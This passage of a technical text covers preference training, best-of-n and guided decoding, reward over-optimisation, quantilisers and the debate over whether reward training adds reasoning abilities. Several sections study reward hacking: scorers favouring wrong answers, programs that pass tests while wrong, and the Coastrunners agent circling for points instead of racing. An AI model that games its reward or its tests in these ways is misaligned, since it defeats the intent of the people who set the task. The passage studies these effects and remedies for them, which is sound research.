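The sharpening that makes a model overconfident also makes its samples more alike. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) calculate how strong this effect can be when people disagree. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer y, 20% prefer y′, and the reference model finds the two equally likely. A reward model that fits these ratings gives y an advantage of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The optimal policy favours y by a ratio of 4^(1/β). At β = 1 the ratio is 4 to 1, the same as among the raters. At β = 0.1 it is about a million to 1, so the model gives y 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1.

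They blame the KL penalty, which is slightly misleading, since a stronger penalty would keep more variety and having none at all can be worse. Their more useful point is that the penalty does two jobs with one setting. It splits into

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

The first term is the cross-entropy, −Σ_y π(y) log π_ref(y), which penalises answers that the reference model finds unlikely. The second is the policy's entropy, which rewards variety. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy its own strength, α, and keep β for the cross-entropy. The optimum becomes

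π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

With α = βT, this is the two-temperature formula from the start of this section. The method, *Soft Preference Learning*, therefore trains a whole-answer temperature of α/β into the model, and ordinary sampling at T = 1 then produces answers at that temperature.

The comparison with ordinary temperature began with stories about a doctor and a relative. A model trained with DPO kept naming the doctor Amelia. Raising its token temperature to 1.4 produced new names, but some of the stories turned into fragments of code. The new method at α/β = 2 also produced more varied names and relatives, with far fewer garbled words.

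For a broader test, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They plotted each of three measures of variety against each of three measures of quality, giving nine trade-off curves. Soft Preference Learning did better than DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine, and also beat top-k, top-p and min-p sampling on six of them. Its quality also fell as the temperature rose, but its text never became mostly nonsense, even at α/β = 11.

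The formula alone doesn't explain that last result. At α/β = 11, the reference model's probability is raised only to the power 1/11, which should increase the total probability of the enormous number of nonsense texts. The likely reason is that this type of training compares pairs of well-formed responses and never teaches the network to raise the probability of nonsense, so the trained model remains some distance from its theoretical optimum.

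Plain DPO did best on easy and medium maths problems, and the extra variety helped only on hard problems when the model had many attempts. On multiple-choice questions, models trained at higher α/β were better calibrated than the fine-tuned model they started from, at similar accuracy. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in one of the datasets. Some disagreement among raters is error, so a model that reproduced every split would also reproduce the mistakes.

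It is less certain how much of the sameness in deployed models comes from reward. An earlier blog post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, argued that common training methods without a penalty can keep raising the logit of a favoured choice without limit. One of its two authors at first blamed training on human feedback for collapse in language models, but later added a note that the evidence had made him think it less responsible. He still stood by the mathematics under its assumptions.

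*Self-distillation*, a newer training method, can reduce variety in another way. The model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer, called the demonstration, and the copy scores every token. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) derives the optimum for this method with a KL penalty. The optimum is again a tilted distribution, but the tilt depends on how much more likely an answer becomes once the copy has seen the demonstration. A correct answer that resembles the demonstration gains more than an equally correct one that doesn't. Since the demonstrations are usually the model's own samples, common solutions become more common, whereas ideal reward training would keep the ratio between equally correct solutions fixed.

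They tested this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to find paths through graphs in which each valid route ran through a different category of words, such as birds or fruits. This let them measure variety by counting the categories in 64 samples. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced relatively few categories, and self-distillation produced even fewer. Adding a bonus for samples that used different categories from the others raised the number significantly.

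On larger graphs, the self-distilled model had the best accuracy on a single attempt but gained little from further attempts. When the researchers cut some of the routes, it failed completely because it had learned only the easy ones. The entropy of individual tokens did not track the variety of routes, which fits the earlier evidence that a higher temperature changes wording more reliably than ideas.

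## Choosing the best of several samples

Reward can also shape an answer without any training. The model's parameters stay as they are, and a program uses the reward while it produces the answer. The simplest way to do this is *best-of-n*:

1. The program draws n complete answers from the model, independently of one another.
2. A scorer, such as a reward model, gives each answer a number.
3. The program returns the answer with the highest score and discards the others.

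(If the score is the model's own log-probability, this becomes a rough search for the mode.)

In the small example, best-of-n returns BD if at least one of the n samples is BD, which has probability 1 − 0.73ⁿ. It returns AC only if every sample is AC, which has probability 0.4ⁿ.

| n | AC | BC | BD | Average reward | KL from reference model | log n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.330 | 0.270 | 0.435 | 0 | 0 |
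| 2 | 0.160 | 0.373 | 0.467 | 0.654 | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.258 | 0.716 | 0.845 | 0.565 | 0.636 |
| 16 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 1.269 | 1.835 |

BD is the least probable answer under the model, yet four samples are enough to return it 72% of the time.

### How far best-of-n moves the distribution

The formula in the last column is an upper bound on the KL divergence. To derive it, suppose the model has so many possible answers that no two samples ever coincide, and give each answer a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its score. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, while the highest of n samples has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor:

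KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/n for the highest of n samples.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that this formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. For n > 1, it is exact only in the limit where every answer's probability approaches zero. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. It therefore works well for long, open-ended answers but badly for a question like "What is the capital of France?", where the same answer keeps coming up. With two equally likely answers, one good and one bad, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000.

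Best-of-n can only return an answer that is among its n samples, so it can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it is in a single sample.

With β near 0.33, the reward-tilted distribution has the same average reward as best-of-4, 0.845. It gives AC, BC and BD probabilities of 0.054, 0.201 and 0.744, and its KL divergence is 0.547, slightly below best-of-4's 0.565. No distribution can reach that average reward with a smaller divergence than the tilted one, so best-of-4 is close to optimal here. Beirami and colleagues found similarly small gaps in their examples.

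Best-of-n still differs from the tilted distribution because it uses only the ranking of the rewards, not their sizes. If BC's reward rose from 0.5 to 0.99, best-of-n would return BD as often as before, but the tilted distribution would favour BC almost as much as BD. The tilted distribution can also favour an answer that the model almost never writes, whereas best-of-n, like real reward training, has to sample the answer first.

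In practice, best-of-n often reaches a given reward with less divergence than reinforcement learning does. This is possible because real training can fall short of the optimum, as explained earlier. But best-of-n takes extra computation, since the program writes and scores n answers for every one it returns, and the user sees nothing until all n are finished.

### Guiding the model token by token

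A program can avoid writing n complete answers if it can tell early on which ones are going well. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a separate network to estimate the value V(s) of an unfinished text s, which is the average final reward if the reference model writes the rest. The program then chooses each token v with probability

π(v | s) ∝ π_ref(v | s) · exp(λ · V(s, v))

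where λ sets how strongly the value counts, like 1/β in reward training. In the small example, A has a value of 0 and B has 0.725. At λ = 1 the probability of B rises from 0.6 to 0.756, and BD ends up at 0.434. Reward training with β = 1 would ideally give 0.762 and 0.437.

The results differ slightly because V is a plain average rather than the soft value from the exact formula. A plain average gives the expected reward when the later tokens are sampled without guidance. Suppose token X leads to a reward of 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, while token Y always leads to 0.2. X has the lower average, but a guided model that started with X could steer towards the full reward. If X and Y start out equally likely, the rule above chooses Y 88% of the time at λ = 20, while the tilted distribution would almost always start with X.

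Mudgal and colleagues trained the value network in two ways. In one, the model writes complete answers, and the network learns to predict each answer's final reward from every point in the answer. In the other, which can use existing text, the network learns to match the value it gives a text to the average value one token later.

The program has to call the value network at every token, in addition to the language model. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) counts this kind of overhead among the drawbacks of steering token probabilities. In a variant with less overhead, the program samples several possible next blocks of, say, 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest value, and continues from there. The user can start reading after the first block. When the reward was the length of the answer, choosing among 6 blocks at a time did about as well as best-of-50.

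For helpfulness and harmlessness, which are harder to judge, the gains were smaller. Guidance by token was little better than other methods. Guidance by block helped substantially, but best-of-n was still better. One likely reason is that the value networks were less accurate than the reward model used to train them. On pairs of finished responses, they matched human preferences about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

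Both methods let developers change the reward without retraining the language model. Mudgal and colleagues noticed that selecting for helpfulness made answers longer, so they added a length penalty during decoding. This kept the length steady, but the guided model won a smaller share of comparisons.

### When the scorer is wrong

So far the scorer has ranked the answers correctly, but suppose it mistakenly ranks AC, the worthless answer, highest. Best-of-n then returns AC whenever at least one sample is AC, which happens with probability 1 − 0.6ⁿ. This probability is 40% for a single sample and 87% for best-of-4. If the scorer still ranks BD above BC, the average true reward falls from 0.435 with a single sample to 0.124 with best-of-4.

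A mistake about such a common answer would be easy to notice. Mistakes about rare answers are harder to notice, because choosing from a few samples improves the result before choosing from more makes it worse. Suppose the scorer is right about AC, BC and BD but gives its highest score to a worthless answer, X, that the model writes 1% of the time (leaving AC with 39%).

| n | Chance of returning X | Average true reward |
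|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.435 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.815 |
| 9 | 9% | 0.887 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.849 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.366 |

By n = 100, the answers are worse than single samples, but someone who watched only the average score would miss this because it keeps rising.

This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Machine learning researchers call it *over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*. It also resembles the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's worth.

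Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the many comparisons they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90% of the labels to train smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used only a proxy to select answers or train a language model, and measured how the gold reward changed.

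The gold reward rose and then fell, both with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d)

Here a reflects the early gains and b the later damage, with separate values for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, the decline can require a very large n to appear. If the peak came at n = 100, the gold reward would return to its starting level only at about n = 5 million. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

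Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount.

Random noise in the scores can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings half a point of gold reward on average, so the average gold reward still rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. One remedy is to periodically collect new judgements on the model's current answers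 and train a new reward model.

The experiment uses the gold reward in place of human judges, so it leaves out one source of error. Human judges can prefer answers that merely look right, and a proxy that matched their judgements perfectly would make the same mistake. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues also found no explicit law for how the effect depends on the amount of preference data. It adds that the same rise and fall appears in methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model.

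### Theory and remedies for best-of-n

A scorer can be accurate on average and still cause this decline. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-n falls short of a good policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most about

C/n + ε·√n

C measures how rarely the model produces good answers. If the goal is one particular answer with probability p, C is 1/p. The first term shrinks as n grows because the samples are more likely to include a good answer. In the second term, ε is the scorer's typical error (the root mean square) on ordinary samples from the model. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely, so it can multiply the average squared error by at most n, and the typical error by at most √n. With ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 at n = 100, but at n = 10,000 it is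 1, the full range of the reward. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow this way.

They propose a more cautious rule, which aims for the distribution

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · max(0, r̂(y) − c)

where r̂ is the scorer's estimate and c is a threshold. Answers below the threshold are excluded, and above it the weight grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially, so a single inflated score has less influence. A separate setting controls the caution, which means that extra samples can't push performance below a guaranteed level. On GSM8K, best-of-n with a general-purpose reward model first raised accuracy and then lowered it, while the cautious rule avoided the decline. The best setting depends on how accurate the scorer is, however, and developers may not know that.

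Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that, under fairly general conditions, the average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their name for the theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", is too strong, because the reward can rise throughout. The result is still useful because a developer who finds a peak knows that no larger n will do better.

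Their remedy is *soft best-of-n*, which draws n samples and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ·r). At λ = 0 every sample is equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. In one test they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the 5% it scored highest. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the best λ had an average true reward about 10% higher than best-of-n. Finding that λ requires true scores for at least some of the responses.

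Two papers from 2026 find the same problem and report mixed success with remedies. *From Curiosity to Caution* shows accuracy on GSM8K rising and then falling as n grows. It argues that Huang and colleagues' rule is too conservative because it rejects good answers that are slightly unusual. Its method trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and lowers the score of answers where the prediction fails. Accuracy then kept improving as n grew. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports the problem in models that control robots. With 75 candidate actions, soft selection helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error.

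### Quantilisers

The remedies so far require some knowledge of how the scorer fails. Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on *quantilisers* examines what a system can guarantee without that knowledge. A quantiliser starts from a distribution over actions that people trust, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks the actions by score and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities.

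In the small example with q = 0.5, the top half consists of all of BD's probability (0.27) and 0.23 of BC's. Doubling these means the quantiliser returns BD 54% of the time and BC 46%. If the scorer wrongly puts AC first, the quantiliser returns AC 80% of the time, up from the original 40%. That is a poor result, but no scoring error could make an output more than twice as likely as it was originally.

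The general guarantee follows from the same fact. Write γ for the trusted distribution and Q for the quantiliser's. No answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so for any cost c that is never negative,

Σ_y Q(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ_y γ(y) c(y)

*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the example of a quantiliser that samples from the top 10%. Its expected harm is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and this limit holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. If a trusted model gives a disastrous answer once in 100,000 prompts, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 1,000.

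Quantilisers also have the highest expected score of any strategy with this guarantee. To keep the guarantee for every possible cost, a strategy must make no answer more than 1/q times as likely as it was originally. A quantiliser raises the top-scoring answers to that limit until their probabilities add up to 1, so no probability can be moved to a better answer without breaking the limit.

Best-of-n obeys the same limit with n = 1/q, so best-of-10 carries the same guarantee as a quantiliser with q = 0.1, though it uses the limit less fully. When no answer is very common, best-of-10 returns an answer at the 91st percentile on average, and the quantiliser returns one at the 95th. But the quantiliser moves further from the original distribution, with a KL divergence of 2.30 compared with 1.40. A program can implement a quantiliser by drawing samples until one's score passes a threshold, which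 takes 1/q draws on average.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted distribution, and it weakens when a system makes many decisions in a row. If a program quantilises five successive steps at q = 0.1, a harmful sequence can become up to 100,000 times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

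Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, adds that the guarantee suits scorers that overrate answers. If the scorer can underrate good answers without limit but overrate bad ones only by a limited amount, either plain imitation or full optimisation offers a better guarantee. Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the trusted distribution. The quantilisers beat agents trained to maximise a flawed reward on all three. They clearly beat plain imitation only on a hopping-robot task and did somewhat worse on the other two, including a pinball game, the only task to which the guarantee applied.

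### Rewards that a program can check

The problems with learned scorers don't arise when a program can check the answer perfectly, because the score is then the true reward and selecting for it can't favour a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues list passing a proof checker or a set of unit tests as possible true rewards. With a perfect check, more samples never hurt, and the second term in their bound disappears.

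For some tasks, a checker can select among samples without a learned scorer. A proof that passes a proof checker is correct, so the only thing left to check is whether the formal statement matches the intended one. But comparing an answer with a known solution works mainly in training and testing, since a user with a new maths problem has no solution to compare with. Selecting among samples then requires a learned scorer or a vote among the samples.

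Many checks are also incomplete. Unit tests cover only some inputs, and comparing final answers accepts a correct number that came from faulty reasoning. Suppose a model solves an easy programming task correctly 20% of the time, and another 2% of its programs are wrong but pass the tests. A random choice among the programs that pass is correct 91% of the time, however many samples the model draws. The incomplete tests therefore limit accuracy to 91%, but drawing more samples doesn't lower it.

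Suppose that on a hard task 0.1% of the programs are correct, while 1% are wrong and pass. With 500 samples, at least one program passes 99.6% of the time, but 9% of the selected programs are correct. Over an equal mix of easy and hard tasks, 13% of the selected programs are wrong when the model gets one attempt, and 50% are wrong when it gets 500. The error rate rises because the extra samples mostly add passes on hard tasks, where a pass is weak evidence that a program is correct.

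Training on the same tests can make this worse. When two answers get the same reward, training without a KL penalty tends to make the more common one even more likely relative to the other. On the hard task, wrong programs that pass the tests are ten times as common as correct ones, so training would tend to favor the wrong programs.

Carey describes older cases in which a program calculated the reward exactly, but the reward did not match the intended goal. In the boat-racing game Coastrunners, an agent trained to maximise its score drove in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. The game counted every point correctly, but its designers had wanted the agent to win.

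## Whether reward training adds abilities or concentrates existing ones

Reward training makes models much better at maths and programming. They may be learning to solve new problems, or becoming more reliable at problems they could already solve some of the time. According to the *sharpening* claim, training on verifiable rewards mostly moves probability onto answers that were already likely under the base model. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) calls this a prominent view.

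Testing the claim requires a cut-off for "likely". The softmax gives every token some probability, so a base model gives every correct answer some probability, even if it is one in a billion. Researchers therefore test whether the base model finds a correct answer within a realistic number of attempts. They usually measure this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A benchmark score is the average over all problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

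### Likelihood as a reward

The purest form of sharpening is the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power α. As noted earlier, it is also the optimum of reward training when the reward is the model's own log-probability. To get a chosen α, the reward must be

r(y) = β(α − 1) · log π_ref(y)

With this reward, exp(r(y)/β) equals π_ref(y)^(α−1), so the reward-tilted distribution is

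π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · π_ref(y)^(α−1) = π_ref(y)^α

Here "most likely" is a special case of "best". In the small example with α = 2 and β = 1, the rewards are −0.92 for AC, −1.11 for BC and −1.31 for BD, so training would favour AC over BD, even though the grader rates BD highest.

A checker adds information that the model's probabilities don't contain. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 1% of the time and a single wrong answer 99% of the time. The power distribution with α = 4 cuts the right answer's probability to about one in 100 million, whereas ideal training with a 0/1 reward and a low β raises it to nearly 1.

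The sharpening claim therefore has two versions. The narrow version is that reward training has much the same effect as rewarding the answers the model was already likely to give. The broad version is that the checker's information matters, but training uses it only to select among answers the base model already gives sometimes.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, work out when rewarding likelihood also improves the answers. If R is the true reward, such as 1 for a correct answer, then

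d/dα E[R] = Cov(R, log π_ref)

with both sides calculated under the power distribution at α. Sharpening helps as long as better answers tend to be more probable. In the small example, the covariance at α = 1 is −0.064, which is why the power distribution lowered the average reward there.

On maths problems the covariance is often positive. Tomihari and Sato used an approximate power sampler with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and accuracy rose from 50.8% to 71.4%. When they ran the sampler on a network with random weights, the likelihood of its answers rose but its accuracy stayed at zero. This is because sharpening can only make knowledge the model already has easier to sample.

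### Base models catch up with more attempts

The best-known evidence for the broad version is Yue, Chen and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared models on maths, code and visual reasoning before and after training on verifiable rewards. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the original models scored higher once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

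The curves can cross when training raises the success rate on one problem and lowers it on another. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 61%.

A base model might also reach correct answers by faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The code results support the same conclusion, and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave the trained model's solutions high probability, but checked this on only two problems.

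*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model solved 23.5% of them on a single sampled attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the gain from short training was in formatting, though longer training modestly improved reasoning.

The sharpening claim explains the gains at small k but not the losses at large k. With a 0/1 reward, ideal training would not lower the model's success rate on any problem, with or without a KL penalty, so the losses must come from how training works in practice.

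He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found one cause in theorem proving, where a proof checker rules out lucky guesses. They used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training raised pass@1 through pass@16 on 200 held-out theorems, but at large k, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the original model.

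He et al. then ranked the correct proofs by their original probability. Training often raised the probability of the most likely proofs but almost never raised that of the rarest. They call this *rank bias*. It fits the earlier analysis, in which a common correct answer gains probability faster than a rare one. But rare proofs matter most at large k. If training raises a success rate of 1 in 512 by a fifth, pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%, while the same relative gain on a problem the model solves half the time makes no visible difference to pass@512.

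The proposed remedy cuts the reward for the most common correct proofs by up to a quarter. With 32 attempts at each of 9,600 training theorems, the original model solved 7,707. The model trained with ordinary GRPO solved 7,860 during its single pass through the theorems, and the one trained with the best revised method solved 8,065.

GRPO also learns nothing from a problem if every answer in the group fails, because all the scores are then zero. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, this happens to 99% of groups of eight. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary training lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points across five models. They then added three rounds in which each model first learned from about 20 worked solutions from a teacher and then trained on problems of suitable difficulty. This raised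 pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models, so the networks could learn to solve more problems than training on their own samples had taught them to solve.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar limit in a controlled task. On harder problems, models first trained on only forward reasoning stopped improving at about 60% accuracy, and those first trained on only backward reasoning stopped at about 50%. A model first trained on both kept improving, because reward training taught it which to use.

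Making outputs more random does not undo the losses. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, but it still trailed the base model at large k. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rewarded entropy for only the first 500 training steps, and accuracy ended at the same level as without the bonus. Changing the penalty seems to work better. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, report that penalties such as the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the initial model to the policy, improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

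### Sampling from the base model instead of training it

If training only sharpens the base model's distribution, better sampling from the base model should produce similar gains. Karan and Du tested this by comparing their power sampler at α = 4 with GRPO training on maths problems from the same collection as MATH500. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. HumanEval contains 164 programming problems, and GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions.

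| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature, T = 0.25 | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampler | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The sampler came close to GRPO on maths and science and beat it on programming, which GRPO had not been trained on. Its answers were also more varied than GRPO's. On MATH500 it beat GRPO at every k above 1 and matched the base model at large k. But lowering the base model's temperature alone produces two thirds of GRPO's gain on MATH500, so much of the apparent effect of training comes from comparing it with a base model sampled at a poor setting.

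The power distribution may not have produced the rest of the gain. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, October 2026) showed that the available samplers do not converge to it with realistic amounts of computation. Karan and Du's method ends up accepting a new draft almost only when it is more probable than the old one. A faster method keeps 64 weighted partial answers, but within 64 tokens about eight of them carry nearly all the weight.

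Talwar and colleagues compared the faster sampler with a much simpler rule. Under that rule, a program writes 16 answers in parallel at low temperature, and after every 64 tokens it keeps the four most probable and copies them. They also used the log-probability reward to train models directly towards the power distribution, and the trained models came much closer to it than the sampler did.

| Method | Base model, MATH500 | Instruct model, MATH500 | Instruct model, GPQA |
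|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 35.9% |
| Low temperature, T = 0.25 | 63.1% | 75.4% | 35.1% |
| Power sampler | 70.6% | 76.9% | 35.8% |
| Simple selection by likelihood | 70.0% | 76.9% | 32.6% |
| Training towards the power distribution | collapsed | 78.4% | 41.0% |

Both models are versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The power sampler raised the base model's score by 31.6 points. Low temperature gave 24.1 of those points, and simple selection gave nearly all the rest.

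The base model collapsed because faithful sharpening, like exact search in translation, favours short texts, and its answers became too short to be useful. The samplers avoided this only because they never reached their target. The instruct model had already learned to write answers of a sensible length, and faithful sharpening gave it the best scores in the table. On a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, faithful sharpening scored 43.6% on MATH500, below the power sampler's 46.6%.

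The evidence thus only partly supports the narrow version of the sharpening claim. Rewarding likelihood can produce large gains in maths, where probable answers are often correct, but the results vary with the model and the task. Other work that Talwar and colleagues review supports the claim. Some models improved at maths even when the reward had little or no relation to correctness, and training on a single example has produced most of the gains usually credited to training on thousands of examples.

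Talwar and colleagues also found that mild sharpening (α = 1.5) raised the instruct model's pass@k at large k, while α = 4 lowered it. The reward came entirely from the model's own probabilities, so a rise in pass@k at large k does not prove that training taught the model anything new.

### Evidence that training adds abilities

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) present the clearest opposing evidence in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They built an artificial language in which each symbol can expand into a string, such as b into dff, and the string can contract back into the symbol. They pretrained a small model on these single steps, so they knew exactly what it had seen. The model then had to reduce a long string to a target symbol within 256 tokens. It received a reward of 1 if it ended on the target in the right format and 0 otherwise.

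On harder problems, the step-by-step solution is too long to fit, so the model needs shortcuts, such as turning bae into a in one step instead of going through bc. The pretraining data contained no such shortcuts. At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After long reward training, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step against the rules. Training first strengthened single steps, and valid shortcuts overtook them only after about 12,500 updates. Another model, trained to imitate its own successful answers, improved faster at first but then stalled, and most of its shortcuts were invalid.

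They found the same pattern when Qwen3-4B simplified logic circuits. The starting model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted the token limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems within 16 attempts at four increasing levels of difficulty, out of 40 at each level. In 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that its training had never demonstrated or required.

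The token limit weakens this result somewhat. With more tokens, the starting models might have solved many of these problems by the long method, in which case training added a shorter one. Zero successes in 1,024 attempts at one problem is also compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%.

Even so, the experiment shows how training that only amplifies what a model already samples can still take it far beyond the base model. Suppose a hard problem needs four shortcuts, and the base model finds each with a probability of 1%. It then finds the whole solution about once in 100 million attempts, too rarely to appear in any realistic number of samples. Easier problems need only one shortcut, so the model sometimes solves them and earns a reward. If training on those problems raises the probability of finding each shortcut to 90%, the model solves the hard problem 66% of the time.

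The parts have to be there, however. When the pretraining data contained few runs of consecutive contractions, shortcuts never became established.

Other studies report gains at larger k. ProRL, a 2025 paper on prolonged training that Abdulsalam and colleagues discuss, argues that after long runs a model can solve problems that the base model can't, even with extensive sampling. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model, which raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning only sharpened the model.

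However, longer training does not always improve a model. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) found that accuracy could drop abruptly late in training, after the model had come to rely on a single strategy. This happened under five common training recipes, including two that penalised distance from the starting model.

Tool use might leave more room for new abilities, because an agent can base each step on what the previous one found. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions that required two searches, the second depending on the first. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 and the original solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. A split at least that uneven would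 arise by chance about 22% of the time. On maths problems without tools, which were not part of the training, each model solved three that the other missed.

The gap was larger for *KARL* (2026), a search agent whose trained version did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. Sixteen is still a small number, since many of the base models that Yue and colleagues tested needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with their trained versions.

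Frontier systems also produced new mathematical proofs in 2026, which shows that models can do more than repeat solutions from their training text. A base model seems unlikely to write a long, original proof within a thousand attempts, so these results favour the idea that reward training builds new combinations of existing skills. But outsiders can't sample from the base models behind closed systems, and these systems may also rely on tools and many parallel attempts, so it is unclear how much reward training contributed.

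### Why pass@k is a disputed test of ability

At very large k, pass@k partly measures guessing. Answers in AIME, an American maths competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. On a question with four options, 16 guesses are almost certain to include it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would form a correct solution if k were astronomically large, but argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts are realistic.

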